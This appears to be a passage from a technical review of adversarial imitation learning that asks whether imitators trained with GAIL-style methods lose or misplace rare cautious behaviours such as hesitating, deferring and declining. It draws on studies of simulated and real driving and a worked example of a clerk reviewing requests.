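Fu and colleagues acknowledge that Ess-InfoGAIL needs labeled examples of every mode and that engineers must choose the number of modes in advance. This is reasonable for a walking robot, because anyone can list walking, running and jumping. Cautious behavior is harder to list. Someone labeling the clerk's records might create modes for quick and slow work and never notice the declines. To collect ten declines by random sampling, they would have to look through about 1,000 requests and know what to look for.

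An unlabeled decline gets no code of its own. The regularizer also rewards Q for confidently assigning every record to one of the existing modes, so Q may learn to treat declines as a kind of slow work. The policy could still decline occasionally under the "slow" code, but only the discriminator would reward it for doing so, as in GAIL. If Q does not classify declining as slow work, declining under that code would reduce the policy's reward.

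Labels also don't solve the problem of brief behaviors, because InfoGAIL keeps the same code for a whole rollout. If a rollout is a clerk's whole day, with many requests and perhaps one decline, a "decline" code would mean refusing everyone all day unless another part of the system switches codes between requests. The robot-dog controller has such a part, a second policy that chooses when to trot, canter or jump. That policy was trained to complete an obstacle course quickly, so its choices there reflect the task reward, not how often real dogs do each behavior.

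## Can an imitator keep a cautious behavior but show it at the wrong moments?

An imitator can stop, pause or decline exactly as often as the demonstrator and still do it in the wrong situations. In *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Igl, Shah and colleagues (2023) traced one form of this problem to how some methods obtain their latent codes. Most of them worked at Waymo, which develops self-driving cars and needs simulated drivers whose behavior is as varied as that of real drivers.

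### How a code can store a red light

During training, an encoder in these methods compresses a driver's whole recorded run, including what happened later, into a code. The policy receives this code along with the current state, and a reconstruction loss penalizes it for departing from the recorded run. A separate component, the prior, learns how often each code occurs. At test time there is no recorded future, so the prior draws a code at random.

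This works for choices that the driver makes freely, such as turning left or right. But a recording also shows the effects of things outside the driver's control. If a car waited because the light was red, the encoder can store "stops here". During training, that code always appears with a red light, so the policy can follow the code and ignore the light. At test time, the code and the light are unrelated. A "stops here" code at a green light makes the car wait unnecessarily, and a "drives on" code at a red light can cause a crash.

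Igl and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision at a traffic light that is red half the time. The driver usually obeys the light but sometimes pays no attention and does the opposite. Suppose this happens in 10 percent of cases. Two kinds of code allow the policy to reproduce every recorded action perfectly. One stores the action itself, and the other stores only whether the driver was attentive. When the prior draws the codes, 100 approaches to the light turn out as follows:

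| | Stops at red | Drives through red | Stops at green | Drives through green | Total stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Code stores the action | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Code stores attention | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 50 |

If the code stores the action, the imitator goes against the light in 50 percent of cases instead of 10, even though it stops exactly as often as the demonstrator. If the code stores whether the driver is attentive, the policy must still use the light to determine an attentive driver's action, and every figure matches the demonstrator's. The reconstruction loss is zero for both codes, so it does not steer training toward the better one.

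The failure isn't certain, because a red light never appeared with a "drives on" code in training, and a policy might happen to follow the light when it first encounters the two together. But following the code always worked in training.

Igl and colleagues also prove a general result for single decisions, assuming perfect reconstruction. Let A be the demonstrator's action, S the state and G the code. The danger arises when

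H(A|G) < I(S; A)

The left side is how uncertain the action remains once the code is known, and the right side is how much the state reveals about the action. In the example, the light reveals 0.37 nats. A code that stores the action leaves no uncertainty, so the condition holds. A code that stores attention leaves 0.69 nats, because an attentive driver is equally likely to stop or go, so the condition fails. If the condition holds and the policy relies on the code as much at test time as the training data allowed, its actions depend less on the state than the demonstrator's did, and with the code that stores the action, they don't depend on the light at all.

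### Rare caution loses almost all its value

A driver who follows random codes still stops at half the red lights, because half of the codes mean "stop here". When situations that call for caution are rarer, the driver responds cautiously in a smaller share of them.

Suppose the clerk declines every request with an odd-looking signature, which is 1 in 100, and approves the rest. Each request is a separate rollout. An imitator whose code stores "declines" draws that code for 1 percent of requests, regardless of the signature. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 have an odd signature. The imitator also declines about 100, but on average only one of those has an odd signature. On average, it therefore approves 99 suspicious requests and declines 99 ordinary ones.

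An imitator that never declined would approve all 100 suspicious requests, so the misplaced declines add almost no protection. But anyone who checked only the overall rate of declining would conclude that the imitator had copied the clerk perfectly. Finding the fault requires testing the imitator in trigger states.

### Training with randomly drawn codes

The remedy that Igl and colleagues propose, called robust type conditioning (RTC), exposes the policy to mismatched codes during training. ("Type" is their word for what the code stores.) Each training batch has two parts:

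1. For some of the recorded runs, the encoder supplies the code. The policy trains on the reconstruction loss and also on an adversarial loss from a discriminator.
2. For the rest, the prior draws the code at random. No recorded run corresponds to this code, so there is nothing to reconstruct, and the policy trains on the adversarial loss alone.

As in InfoGAIL, the discriminator doesn't receive the code. Suppose the policy follows random codes at the traffic light. It drives through red in 25 percent of all cases, compared with 5 percent for the demonstrator, so the ideal GAIL reward for doing so is log(1 + 5/25), or 0.18. The reward for stopping at red is log(1 + 45/25), or 1.03. The policy therefore gets a higher reward for stopping at a red light even when the code is "drives on".

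The policy can't distinguish the encoder's codes from the prior's, so it can't respond to the former without responding to the latter. It can satisfy both losses only if the code stores something that makes sense under either light, such as attention. Another part of the training loss discourages the encoder from storing information the policy doesn't use.

This may work less well for rare behavior. If the discriminator receives both the clerk's signature check and the decision, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the clerk is 0.0101 for an imitator that declines a random 1 percent of requests, but 0.0069 for one that never declines. The adversarial loss could therefore train a policy that declines at the wrong moments to stop declining altogether, and only the reconstruction loss would counteract this. This risk is much smaller at the traffic light, because never stopping is worse than stopping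 at random.

### The Double Goal Problem

Igl and colleagues' first experiment used a point that moves toward one of two slowly drifting goals. The demonstrator chose the lower goal 75 percent of the time, although both were equally easy to reach. The goals' starting positions and directions varied at random, so the task combined a free choice with events outside the demonstrator's control. The researchers measured task success by counting the steps the imitator spent within 0.1 units of either goal. They also used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how often the imitator and the demonstrator ended up at each goal.

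They used MGAIL, a version of GAIL that computes policy updates by differentiating through the simulator, and added a cloning loss because it improved performance. Averaged over 20 training runs, the methods compared as follows:

- MGAIL succeeded at the task more often than behavior cloning, but matched the demonstrator's choice of goals much less closely than RTC.
- A version of InfoGAIL built on MGAIL did worse at the task than MGAIL and matched the choices no better.
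- NaiveHierarchy, which has an encoder and a discriminator but never trains on randomly drawn codes, matched the choices very well but was worse at reaching the goals.
- RTC had the best task performance and also matched the choices well.

NaiveHierarchy shows the same pattern as the traffic light example. It picked each goal about as often as it should have, but its codes apparently also stored the goals' recorded positions, which did not help when the goals moved differently.

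### Real traffic

The second experiment used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 487,000 nine-second segments of real driving. The simulation replayed some road users from the recordings while the imitator controlled others. Here the unpredictable events were mostly the actions of other cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

Two of the measures compare distributions. Curvature mismatch is the divergence between the imitator's and the human drivers' choices of lane where lanes branch, and progress mismatch is the divergence between the distances they cover. Path error is the average distance from the recorded path in the best of 16 attempts. Lower is better throughout:

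| Method | Segments with a collision | Path error (m) | Curvature mismatch (×10⁻³) | Progress mismatch (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.16% | – | – | – |
| MGAIL | 5.39% | 1.34 | 1.32 | 3.81 |
| Symphony | 6.39% | 1.40 | 0.97 | 6.44 |
| InfoGAIL version, continuous code | 5.21% | 1.29 | 1.24 | 4.40 |
| InfoGAIL version, discrete code | 4.82% | 1.35 | 0.77 | 4.01 |
| NaiveHierarchy | 35.08% | 1.12 | 1.76 | 2.54 |
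| RTC, continuous code | 4.23% | 1.15 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| RTC, discrete code | 4.21% | 1.12 | 0.89 | 2.56 |

(Symphony is an earlier method whose codes are the lane segments a car will use, which reveal where it goes but not when.)

NaiveHierarchy collided in 35 percent of segments, 6.5 times as often as MGAIL, but it matched human driving distances more closely than MGAIL did. A car that brakes at the wrong moments can still cover a realistic distance in nine seconds. Igl and colleagues attribute the collisions to codes that stored when to brake or start driving.

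NaiveHierarchy also had a discriminator, so adversarial training alone did not prevent this. During training, its codes always came from the recording the simulation was replaying, and nothing penalized the policy for relying on them. Adding random codes cut the collision rate to about 4.2 percent, which is still 3.6 times the human rate.

These results support the explanation but don't test it directly. The researchers did not count how often cars stopped at red lights or yielded to pedestrians, and collisions can have other causes. They also acknowledge that RTC aims to match the overall distribution of behavior, and they leave matching it under particular circumstances to future work. That work would have to capture, for example, how a driver might become more hesitant in heavy traffic.

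Popular scores for traffic simulators can be high even when cautious behavior appears at the wrong moments. Zhang, Sakaridis and Van Gool (2024), in *TrafficBots V1.5*, report that the best simulators in that year's Waymo challenge did not take traffic lights into account. The top one scored 0.756 for realism, compared with 0.699 for TrafficBots V1.5, which received the lights as input. They suggest that the data might be imbalanced and the measures flawed. The challenge added a measure of red-light violations in 2025, but according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), its weight in the overall score is only 0.05.

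### Which designs are exposed?

The problem can affect any method that infers codes from future events and then draws them at random. Even a code as simple as a goal position can reveal too much. If a car covers only 20 meters in nine seconds, its goal also reveals that it probably had to wait.

The method of Wang and colleagues uses such an encoder, so in principle it could have this problem. Igl and colleagues point out that the method assumes a deterministic environment, where nothing outside the agent's control varies. When traffic lights change, the discriminator might not help, because it also receives the code. If every "stops here" demonstration had a red light, the discriminator would have no human example of that code at a green light. An ideal discriminator would then give zero reward at a green light whether the car waited or drove on.

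*TrafficBots V1.5* infers a "personality" for each road user from the recorded run. It draws the personality at random in 10 percent of training episodes, which resembles part of RTC, but it has no discriminator. It penalizes information in the personality only above 1 nat. Storing whether a traffic light that is red half the time will be red takes only 0.69 nats, so the personality could contain this without penalty.

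Newer systems that learn from unlabeled video have a related weakness. In these systems, one network infers a code from two consecutive frames, and a second predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that, for a linear model, the best code always contains information about outside events if those events vary enough. They then tested a nonlinear system by replacing the later frame with one that showed a different-looking robot performing the same action. The prediction resembled the replacement frame more than the real one, so the code had stored the robot's appearance as well as its action.

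Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) argue in *You Can't Count on Luck* that policies given a desired outcome instead of a code can also choose actions that succeeded only by luck. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) give an example with two actions in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. One action earns 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the other earns 6 or 4. A policy that aims for the highest recorded result picks the first, because only that action has earned 10, although its average is 0 and the other's is 5. Similarly, a policy trained on records of drivers who sped through junctions without crashing could learn to speed through them.

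One alternative to RTC is to separate the driver's choices from outside events. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang and Schuurmans, 2022) adds a constraint that removes information about the environment's randomness from the code. Villaflor and colleagues use one code for the driver's intentions and another for events such as lights changing. Both of their encoders receive the whole run, so the intention code could still store whether the light was red. But their system tries each intention against several possible futures and picks the one with the best worst-case outcome, so it would reject driving on if the light might stay red.

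### Caution that comes too early

Simulated cars can also react to a danger before they could know about it. *CaFe* (Tung, Phoolari and colleagues, 2026) studies traffic simulators in which an engineer instructs one car to do something, such as cut in late ahead of another. In some of these simulators, the other cars also receive the instruction or the first car's unexecuted plan, so the car behind slows down before the cut-in begins.

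To measure this, they ran each scene twice with the same random numbers. In the second run, the instructed cars repeated exactly the same movements, but the simulator no longer received their instructions. Any change in the other cars' behavior therefore came from leaked information. After eight seconds, the share of nearby moving cars displaced by more than half a meter was:

| What each car receives about the others | Cars affected | Realism score |
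|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 82.7% | 0.7651 |
| Planned movements | 26.7% | 0.7628 |
| Predictions from visible movement only | 0% | 0.7631 |

The design with the most leakage had the highest realism score of the three. These simulators use diffusion models instead of adversarial imitation, and a displaced car has not necessarily braked. But the results show again that a standard score does not always reflect whether a reaction has the right cause.

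### Why InfoGAIL is exposed differently

Li and colleagues' InfoGAIL draws its codes at random during both training and testing. The code never predicts the light, so the policy can't learn to infer the light from it. This fits the Waymo results, where the two InfoGAIL versions had slightly fewer collisions than MGAIL.

InfoGAIL's risk comes from its reward for making the code easy to recognize. With two equally likely codes, a car could always stop under one and always drive on under the other. In the traffic-light example, this would raise the mutual information from 0 to 0.69 and worsen the adversarial part of the objective by 0.20 (twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence). With a weight above about 0.29 on the mutual-information term, this policy would score better than one that obeys the light under both codes. The incentive would be weaker if the car could reveal the code harmlessly, for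 example by keeping to a different side of its lane under each code.

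## What makes hesitating, deferring or declining easier or harder to lose than other rare behaviors?

If a careful refusal and a careless mistake each make up 1 percent of the demonstrations, rarity alone does not make the refusal easier to lose. Any difference must come from other properties of caution, such as how briefly it lasts or whether it ends the task. Some of these properties make caution easier to lose, and others protect it.

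### Rare overall, common in trigger states

Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, 125 are suspicious, and the clerk declines 100 of those and approves the other 25. An imitator that never declines acts differently from the clerk on only 1 percent of all requests, but on 80 percent of the suspicious ones.

Training responds mainly to the overall Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between the clerk and this imitator. The divergence is 0.42 on suspicious requests alone, but GAIL's objective weights each state by how often it occurs, so those requests add only 0.0053 to the total. That is not much more than the 0.0035 when all requests look alike.

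Real trigger states can be much rarer. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), a study of simulated driving, describes a Waymo dataset of safety-critical events that make up less than 0.03 percent of daily driving.

But if the imitator can recognize suspicious requests, mode dropping can favor declining, because that is the clerk's most common response to them. Suppose the imitator can give only one response to each kind of request. For suspicious requests, the JS divergence is 0.42 if it always approves and 0.075 if it always declines. Mode dropping would then remove the clerk's 25 approvals of suspicious requests and make the imitator more careful than the clerk.

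The imitator has to recognize these requests fairly reliably, though. Suppose it relies on a warning sign that appears on 80 percent of suspicious requests and 5 percent of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 requests, the sign appears on 100 suspicious ones and about 494 ordinary ones. The clerk declines 80 of these roughly 594 flagged requests, or 13.5 percent, so declining is still the less common response even though the sign is quite informative. Declining becomes more common only if over 62.5 percent of the flagged requests are suspicious.

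Even with a perfect sign, training on ordinary requests could push a neural network toward approving suspicious ones too, because it uses many of the same parameters for both. There are 79 ordinary requests for every suspicious one.

### Rare recklessness disappears too

Suppose the clerk also approves 1 request in 100 without reading it. The imitator incurs the same small penalty for dropping this habit as for dropping an equally rare refusal, but dropping the habit makes it safer. An imitator that loses rare behavior can therefore perform better than its demonstrators.

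In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found this effect in chess. They trained language-model-style networks to predict the next characters in transcripts of human games, without access to the board or the rules. Each network learned only from players below a certain rating.

The researchers then varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks its less likely options. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves with the probabilities it learned. At 0.001, it almost always picks the most likely move. At that setting, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500.

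Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Weak players make different blunders in the same position, so the most common move is often a good one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a chess engine's top move from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

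They also prove that, if all demonstrators contribute equally to every situation, an imitator that copies their average probabilities exactly cannot outperform the best of them. The improvement therefore came from leaving out rare moves. This was not enough for a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 to surpass them. The researchers suggest that these players' moves were less varied.

These models lost rare moves because of a sampling setting, not adversarial training. InfoGAIL is an adversarial example of an imitator that outperformed its human demonstrator, but it needed an extra reward for speed. In the crash-distance test by Li and colleagues, the car averaged 1,227 with that reward and 1,124 without it, compared with the human's 1,204.

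The same setting that removes blunders can also remove caution. A common way to apply a temperature τ is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose an imitator has learned the original clerk's rates of 97, 2 and 1 percent exactly. At a temperature of 0.5, it declines about 1 request in 9,400 instead of 1 in 100. But if it recognizes suspicious requests and has learned to decline 80 percent of them, it declines 94 percent of them at the same temperature.

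Whether a majority vote preserves caution also depends on how many demonstrators are careful. If ten clerks all refuse the same kind of request, the vote keeps the refusal, but if only the most experienced clerk notices the problem and refuses, the vote discards the refusal as if it were a mistake.

### Short pauses leave little trace

Suppose a driver hesitates for half a second at a junction in one run out of ten. Each run lasts a minute and is recorded at ten frames per second, so the hesitation takes up 5 of every 6,000 frames, or 0.08 percent. An imitator that never hesitates incurs a JS penalty of about 0.0003, a twelfth of the penalty for never declining in the original clerk example.

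The GAIL car that swung left after passing on the right apparently received little penalty for a few wrong frames. A car that leaves out a half-second pause probably receives even less, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

Dropping steps from demonstrations can remove pauses before training begins. To make imitation harder, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) followed Ho and Ermon in keeping only one of every 20 steps from demonstrations of simulated robots in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. A five-step pause would have a 25 percent chance of appearing at all in such a dataset.

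Filtering driving data can also remove longer waits. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) left out segments in which the car's average speed was below 0.7 meters per second. Many of these were presumably ordinary traffic queues, but such a filter also removes segments in which drivers waited out of caution.

A brief hesitation can also become a permanent stop instead of disappearing. If the policy receives only the current frame, it may be unable to tell how long the car has been standing still. During a five-frame pause, the driver stays put in four frames and sets off in the fifth, so a policy that always picks the most common action would never set off.

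Declining may take only one step too, but a refused application usually has a label that an engineer can count.

### Reasons missing from the recording

A clerk may pause because a customer sounds nervous, but the recording contains only the typed form. Grislain and colleagues give the example of a driver who reacts to a honk that the car's sensors don't detect.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, show what an imitator learns in such cases. Let o be what the imitator observes and S the full state, which the demonstrator knows. If the policy can represent any probabilities, supervised imitation leads to:

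π(o) = E[π_E(S) | S looks like o]

The imitator therefore copies the demonstrator's average behavior across the states that look the same to it. If nothing in the form reveals which requests are suspicious, it declines 1 percent of all requests at random.

When the reasons for caution are hidden, it therefore lacks the protection it has in recognizable trigger states. Declining becomes a 1 percent response to every request instead of an 80 percent response to a few, and adversarial training can easily lose a response that rare. The few refusals that survive also protect hardly anyone, as with the randomly drawn codes at the traffic light.

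However, other behaviors can have this problem too. A clerk's careless approvals may be due to tiredness or distraction, which the recording is just as unlikely to include.

### Caution the demonstrator never needed

A demonstrator who has better information than the imitator may have had no reason to be cautious. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between the demonstrator's and imitator's policies the imitation gap. Grislain and colleagues illustrate it with a car that learns from recordings made in clear weather and then has to drive in fog. The car should slow down, but the demonstrator could see far ahead and never needed to. Neither cloning nor GAIL would teach the car to slow down, because that behavior is missing from the recordings.

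In a puzzle by Weihs and colleagues, one door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long, fixed code. One of the other doors gives a reward of 2, and the rest give a penalty of 2. The demonstrator knows where the larger reward is and always goes straight to it, so it never demonstrates opening the safe door. The imitator doesn't know where the larger reward is, because the location changes each time. With four doors, it can only guess among the three that need no code, and it loses 0.67 per attempt on average.

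In the paper's experiments, methods that only imitated scored −0.59. A group of methods that learned from recorded demonstrations scored −0.09, but it included both GAIL and a method that received the true reward, so the result does not show how GAIL did on its own. The paper's method scored 1 by relying on the true reward wherever the imitator could not predict the demonstrator's choice.

Weihs and colleagues also tested how much the difference in information matters. They trained cloned policies to find a goal in a grid and varied how far the demonstrator and the imitator could see. The imitator did almost as well as possible when both could see equally far, but much worse when the demonstrator could see even slightly farther. The largest differences did not always produce the worst results.

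The evidence from driving is more mixed. Grislain and colleagues used recordings of human drivers to train simulated cars, some of which could see only 4 or 6 meters around them. They compared cloning alone with cloning plus a penalty for collisions and leaving the road:

| What the car could see | Collided, cloning | Collided, with penalty | Left the road, cloning | Left the road, with penalty |
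|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recorded scene | 22.2% | 21.2% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| 6 meters | 23.6% | 23.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 meters | 24.4% | 24.5% | 7.3% | 4.2% |

The penalty taught the cars to brake hard when another vehicle or the edge of the road came into view, which the human drivers rarely had to do. It helped most in keeping the car with the narrowest view on the road, but did not reduce that car's collisions. Among the cars trained by cloning alone, those with a restricted view left the road less often than the one that could see everything. These results show that penalties can teach caution missing from the demonstrations, but they do not show that the difference in vision caused most of the failures. Grislain and colleagues expect GAIL to have similar problems but did not test it.

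Nguyen and colleagues instead changed the demonstrator, a program that drives in the CARLA simulator with perfect knowledge of the traffic. They made it brake near visible hazards, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming cars when turning. They also stopped it from reacting to things the imitator's sensors could not detect.

With these demonstrations, the same imitator's driving score on long routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1, while the demonstrator's score stayed at 73. On a test with short routes, the imitator's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. This is good evidence that a demonstrator can drive well without teaching the caution that the imitator needs. But Nguyen and colleagues made all the changes together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from more cautious driving. The imitator also learned by cloning rather than by adversarial imitation.

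The imitation gap is the strongest reason to expect caution to disappear more readily than recklessness. Well-informed demonstrators need less caution, so they show less of it. The opposite can also happen, because a car with sensors all around it may need less caution than a human driver with blind spots.

More recordings from the same well-informed demonstrator would not help, because they would not contain the missing behavior either. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) proposes adding prior beliefs about the rewards in important states, so that the imitator can learn to explore when the demonstrator did not need to.

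### Declining can end the rewards

Kostrikov and colleagues describe another bias that affects declining and sometimes deferring. GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. Many implementations give this reward at every step and none after a run ends, so the imitator can get more total reward just by making the run last longer.

Suppose a request takes 100 steps to process, and declining it at step 10 ends the run. If D is 0.5 throughout, each step gives a reward of 0.69, so the total reward is 69 for processing the whole request and only about 7 for declining it.

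Some implementations use log D, which is never positive. Others use log D − log(1 − D), the reward in a related method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). The total rewards are:

| Reward per step | Declines at step 10, D = 0.5 | Continues to step 100, D = 0.5 | Declines at step 10, D = 0.1 | Continues to step 100, D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 6.9 | 69 | 1.1 | 11 |
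| log D | −6.9 | −69 | −23 | −230 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | −22 | −220 |

With log D as the reward, the imitator has an incentive to quit too often. The AIRL reward has no such bias when D is 0.5, but early in training the discriminator can easily recognize the imitator, so D is low. Kostrikov and colleagues report that imitators then often learn to end runs early.

Even a discriminator that recognizes suspicious requests may not overcome the usual reward's bias. Suppose the imitator approves all of them, while the clerk approves 20 percent. Each of the 91 steps from the tenth onward then gives a reward of log(1 + 0.2), or 0.18, for a total of about 17. If the imitator declines a share q of suspicious requests, declining gives a reward of log(1 + 0.8/q), which reaches 17 only when q falls to about 1 in 20 million. At any higher rate, continuing earns more, so training pushes the rate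 down. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, the two are equal when q is about 1 in 70,000, still far below the clerk's 80 percent.

This doesn't contradict Ho and Ermon's proof that GAIL's ideal solution matches the demonstrator, because the proof assumes endless runs. The problem arises because the imitator gets no reward after a run ends. Kostrikov and colleagues fix it by treating "the run is over" as a state that the discriminator also scores. If the imitator declines as often as the clerk, D is 0.5 in that state too. The 90 steps after a decline then give a reward of 0.69 each, and both choices give a total of 69.

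They found that the bias can be large. They trained a simulated one-legged robot with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so the robot learned nothing from demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than cloning, because the constant reward encouraged it to keep going.

In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible. With the usual reward, it failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but it learned quickly once the discriminator also scored the end of the run. The demonstrations ended in success, not refusal, so the bias can discourage any behavior that ends a run. Applying this result to declining is an inference, but the incentive is the same.

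Where runs usually end in accidents, the bias can make an imitator more careful. Li and colleagues used a constant bonus in their driving tests for this purpose, since crashing or leaving the lane ended the run. Such a bonus could even produce caution that nobody demonstrated. Suppose the usual reward is 0.69 per step, and slowing down in fog forfeits five steps of reward, or about 3.5. If a crash would lose 50 steps of reward, or about 35, slowing down is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of a crash by more than 10 percentage points.

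But the same bonus would discourage a car from pulling over and handing control to a person if doing so ended the run. The training loss of InfoGAIL's Wasserstein critic does not change if every score shifts by the same amount, so the critic may happen to favor either long or short runs.

Hesitating does not usually end a run, so the usual reward does not penalize it as it does behaviors that end the run early. It may even give extra reward for a pause that makes the run longer, whereas a log D reward penalizes every additional step. The effect on deferring depends on whether the run continues after the handover.

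Standard driving scores can also favor stopping. Nguyen and colleagues note that a car can sometimes get a higher CARLA driving score by stopping early on a long route, because every violation reduces the score for the whole route. An imitator that stops early too often could therefore look safer than it is.

### How the three behaviors compare

None of these experiments measured how often an adversarial imitator hesitated, deferred or declined compared with its demonstrator. In the table, "partly measured" means an experiment tested a closely related effect, and "reasoning" means the entry is supported only by argument or calculation.

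| Property | Hesitating | Deferring | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in trigger states | Harder to lose if the imitator recognizes them (reasoning) | Harder to lose if the imitator recognizes them (reasoning) | Harder to lose if the imitator recognizes them (reasoning) |
| Brief | Easier to lose, but may become a permanent stop (reasoning) | Easier to lose if the handover is a single step (reasoning) | Easier to lose, but simpler to label and count (reasoning) |
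| Reason missing from the recording | Easier to lose or misplace, and often hard to spot (reasoning) | Easier to lose or misplace, unless the handover includes an explanation (reasoning) | Easier to lose or misplace, unless the record includes the grounds for refusal (reasoning) |
| Demonstrator had better information | Easier to lose (partly measured, in cloned drivers) | Easier to lose (reasoning) | Easier to lose (reasoning) |
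| Reward of −log(1 − D), with nothing after the run ends | Little effect, or harder to lose if pausing lengthens the run (reasoning) | Easier to lose if the handover ends the run (reasoning) | Easier to lose (partly measured, in robot arms that failed to finish tasks) |
| Reward of log D, with nothing after the run ends | Easier to lose if pausing lengthens the run (reasoning) | Too frequent if the handover ends the run (reasoning) | Too frequent (reasoning) |

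## What has been measured about caution in imitated driving?

Driving offers some of the closest comparisons between adversarial imitators and recorded human behavior. Researchers have measured lane changes, crashes, time off the road and hard braking in both. Of these, only hard braking resembles cautious behavior, and only loosely.

### Hard braking

In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) trained policies with GAIL and behavioral cloning on NGSIM, a public dataset with 45 minutes of traffic from each of two California highways. Each policy controlled a car's acceleration and turning. One version of each method had a memory of earlier moments, while the other responded only to the current one. They also tested simpler models for comparison, including a controller with fixed rules.

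Each policy drove one car through 1,000 ten-second scenes, 20 times per scene, while the surrounding cars mostly replayed their recorded movements. A hard brake meant slowing down at more than 3 m/s².

GAIL with memory came closest to the human drivers on lane changes, crashes and time off the road, but not on hard braking. The policy apparently braked hard too seldom, since the researchers explain that it "rarely takes extreme actions". They plotted the rates in a chart without stating the figures.

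This could be mode dropping, but the policy's design may also explain it. Each policy chose its actions from a Gaussian, which has only one peak. Suppose drivers in some situation slow at 1 m/s² in 95 percent of cases and brake at 4 m/s² in the other 5 percent. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 1.15 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.65 m/s², so it exceeds 3 m/s² only 0.2 percent of the time. Even if cloning found this Gaussian exactly, hard braking would be about 20 times too rare. In the experiment, the cloned policy with memory also produced mostly small accelerations.

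A low rate of hard braking can come from a careful driver or an oblivious one. A driver who keeps a long gap seldom needs to brake hard, and Kuefler and colleagues use hard braking as a sign of dangerous situations. But their crudest model, which drew its actions from the same Gaussian regardless of the traffic, also never braked hard, and it crashed often. Telling the two kinds of driver apart would require comparing how the imitator and the human drivers respond to the same hazard. The study compared only overall rates, so it does not show whether the imitator braked at the wrong moments.

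GAIL's lane-change rate was closer to the human rate than any other method's. Highway drivers change lanes only occasionally, so GAIL does not lose every uncommon behavior.

Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended this work to many cars at once. A policy trained to drive one car among replayed traffic quickly got worse as it took over more cars, so they trained up to 100 cars together with a shared policy. They also reduced the reward by R when a car crashed or left the road, and by R/2 when it braked hard. In one version, the braking penalty starts at a deceleration of 2 m/s² and rises to R/2 at 3 m/s².

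The penalties reduced crashes, time off the road and hard braking. Less hard braking is better imitation only if the cars had been braking hard more often than people do, and the earlier single-car policy braked hard less often than people do. A penalty on all hard braking could also discourage emergency stops. If it applied at each of ten steps per second, the penalty for a one-second stop would total 5R, compared with R for a crash that counted once. Crashes still fell, perhaps because the cars learned to slow down earlier. That would be more cautious driving, but these measures do not show whether it happened.

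### Crashes and the worst runs

In the single-car experiment, GAIL policies crashed and left the road less often than policies trained by behavioral cloning. Part of this difference may come from GAIL's reward rather than from copying careful drivers. Kostrikov and colleagues found that GAIL's usual reward can encourage an imitator to prolong a run whatever the demonstrations show, and each simulation in this experiment ended early if the car crashed, left the road or reversed.

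Some of the crashes also had causes other than the imitator's driving. The rule-based controller should never have crashed, but it did so about as often as GAIL with memory. Kuefler and colleagues suggest it crashed because the replayed cars could not fully react to it.

City driving provides a larger test. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, trained a planner for Waymo's self-driving cars on 10 million ten-second recordings from San Francisco. They used MGAIL, the version of GAIL that differentiates through the simulator, and gave each policy the route to follow. On 82,198 test segments, the results were:

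| | Success | Left the route | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 98.62% | 1.07% | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| Cloning | 94.18% | 0.69% | 4.60% | 0.75% |
| MGAIL | 97.45% | 0.74% | 1.20% | 0.77% |
| MGAIL with cloning | 98.22% | 0.69% | 0.77% | 0.37% |

The best policy achieved 99.6 percent of the recorded driving's success rate, but it collided in about 630 segments, compared with about 40 for the recorded driving. The success rates are close partly because the policy left its route less often than the recorded driving did, and a missed turn counts as much as a crash.

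As in the highway experiment, the other cars could not react. In a separate test on crowded streets, where the planner had to follow new routes, its collision rate fell from 14.1 to 7.3 percent when nearby cars could react. The gap between the planner and the recorded driving is therefore probably smaller than the table shows, although the cars that could react may have caused some collisions themselves.

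Bronstein and colleagues warn that averages over a large dataset can hide poor performance in rare, difficult situations. To find such situations, they trained a classifier on human-labeled examples to predict collisions and close calls. The most difficult group contained 2,401 segments, or 2.9 percent of the test set. If a policy's success rate fell by 10 percentage points in that group alone, its overall rate would fall by only 0.3 points.

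All the policies and the recorded driving did worse on the difficult segments. The policies trained with MGAIL outperformed cloning at every level of difficulty, by the most on the hardest segments. This is evidence that adversarial training does not make an imitator less safe than cloning when caution matters most. But it is only indirect evidence about caution, because a car can avoid a collision without slowing down or waiting as the recorded driver did.

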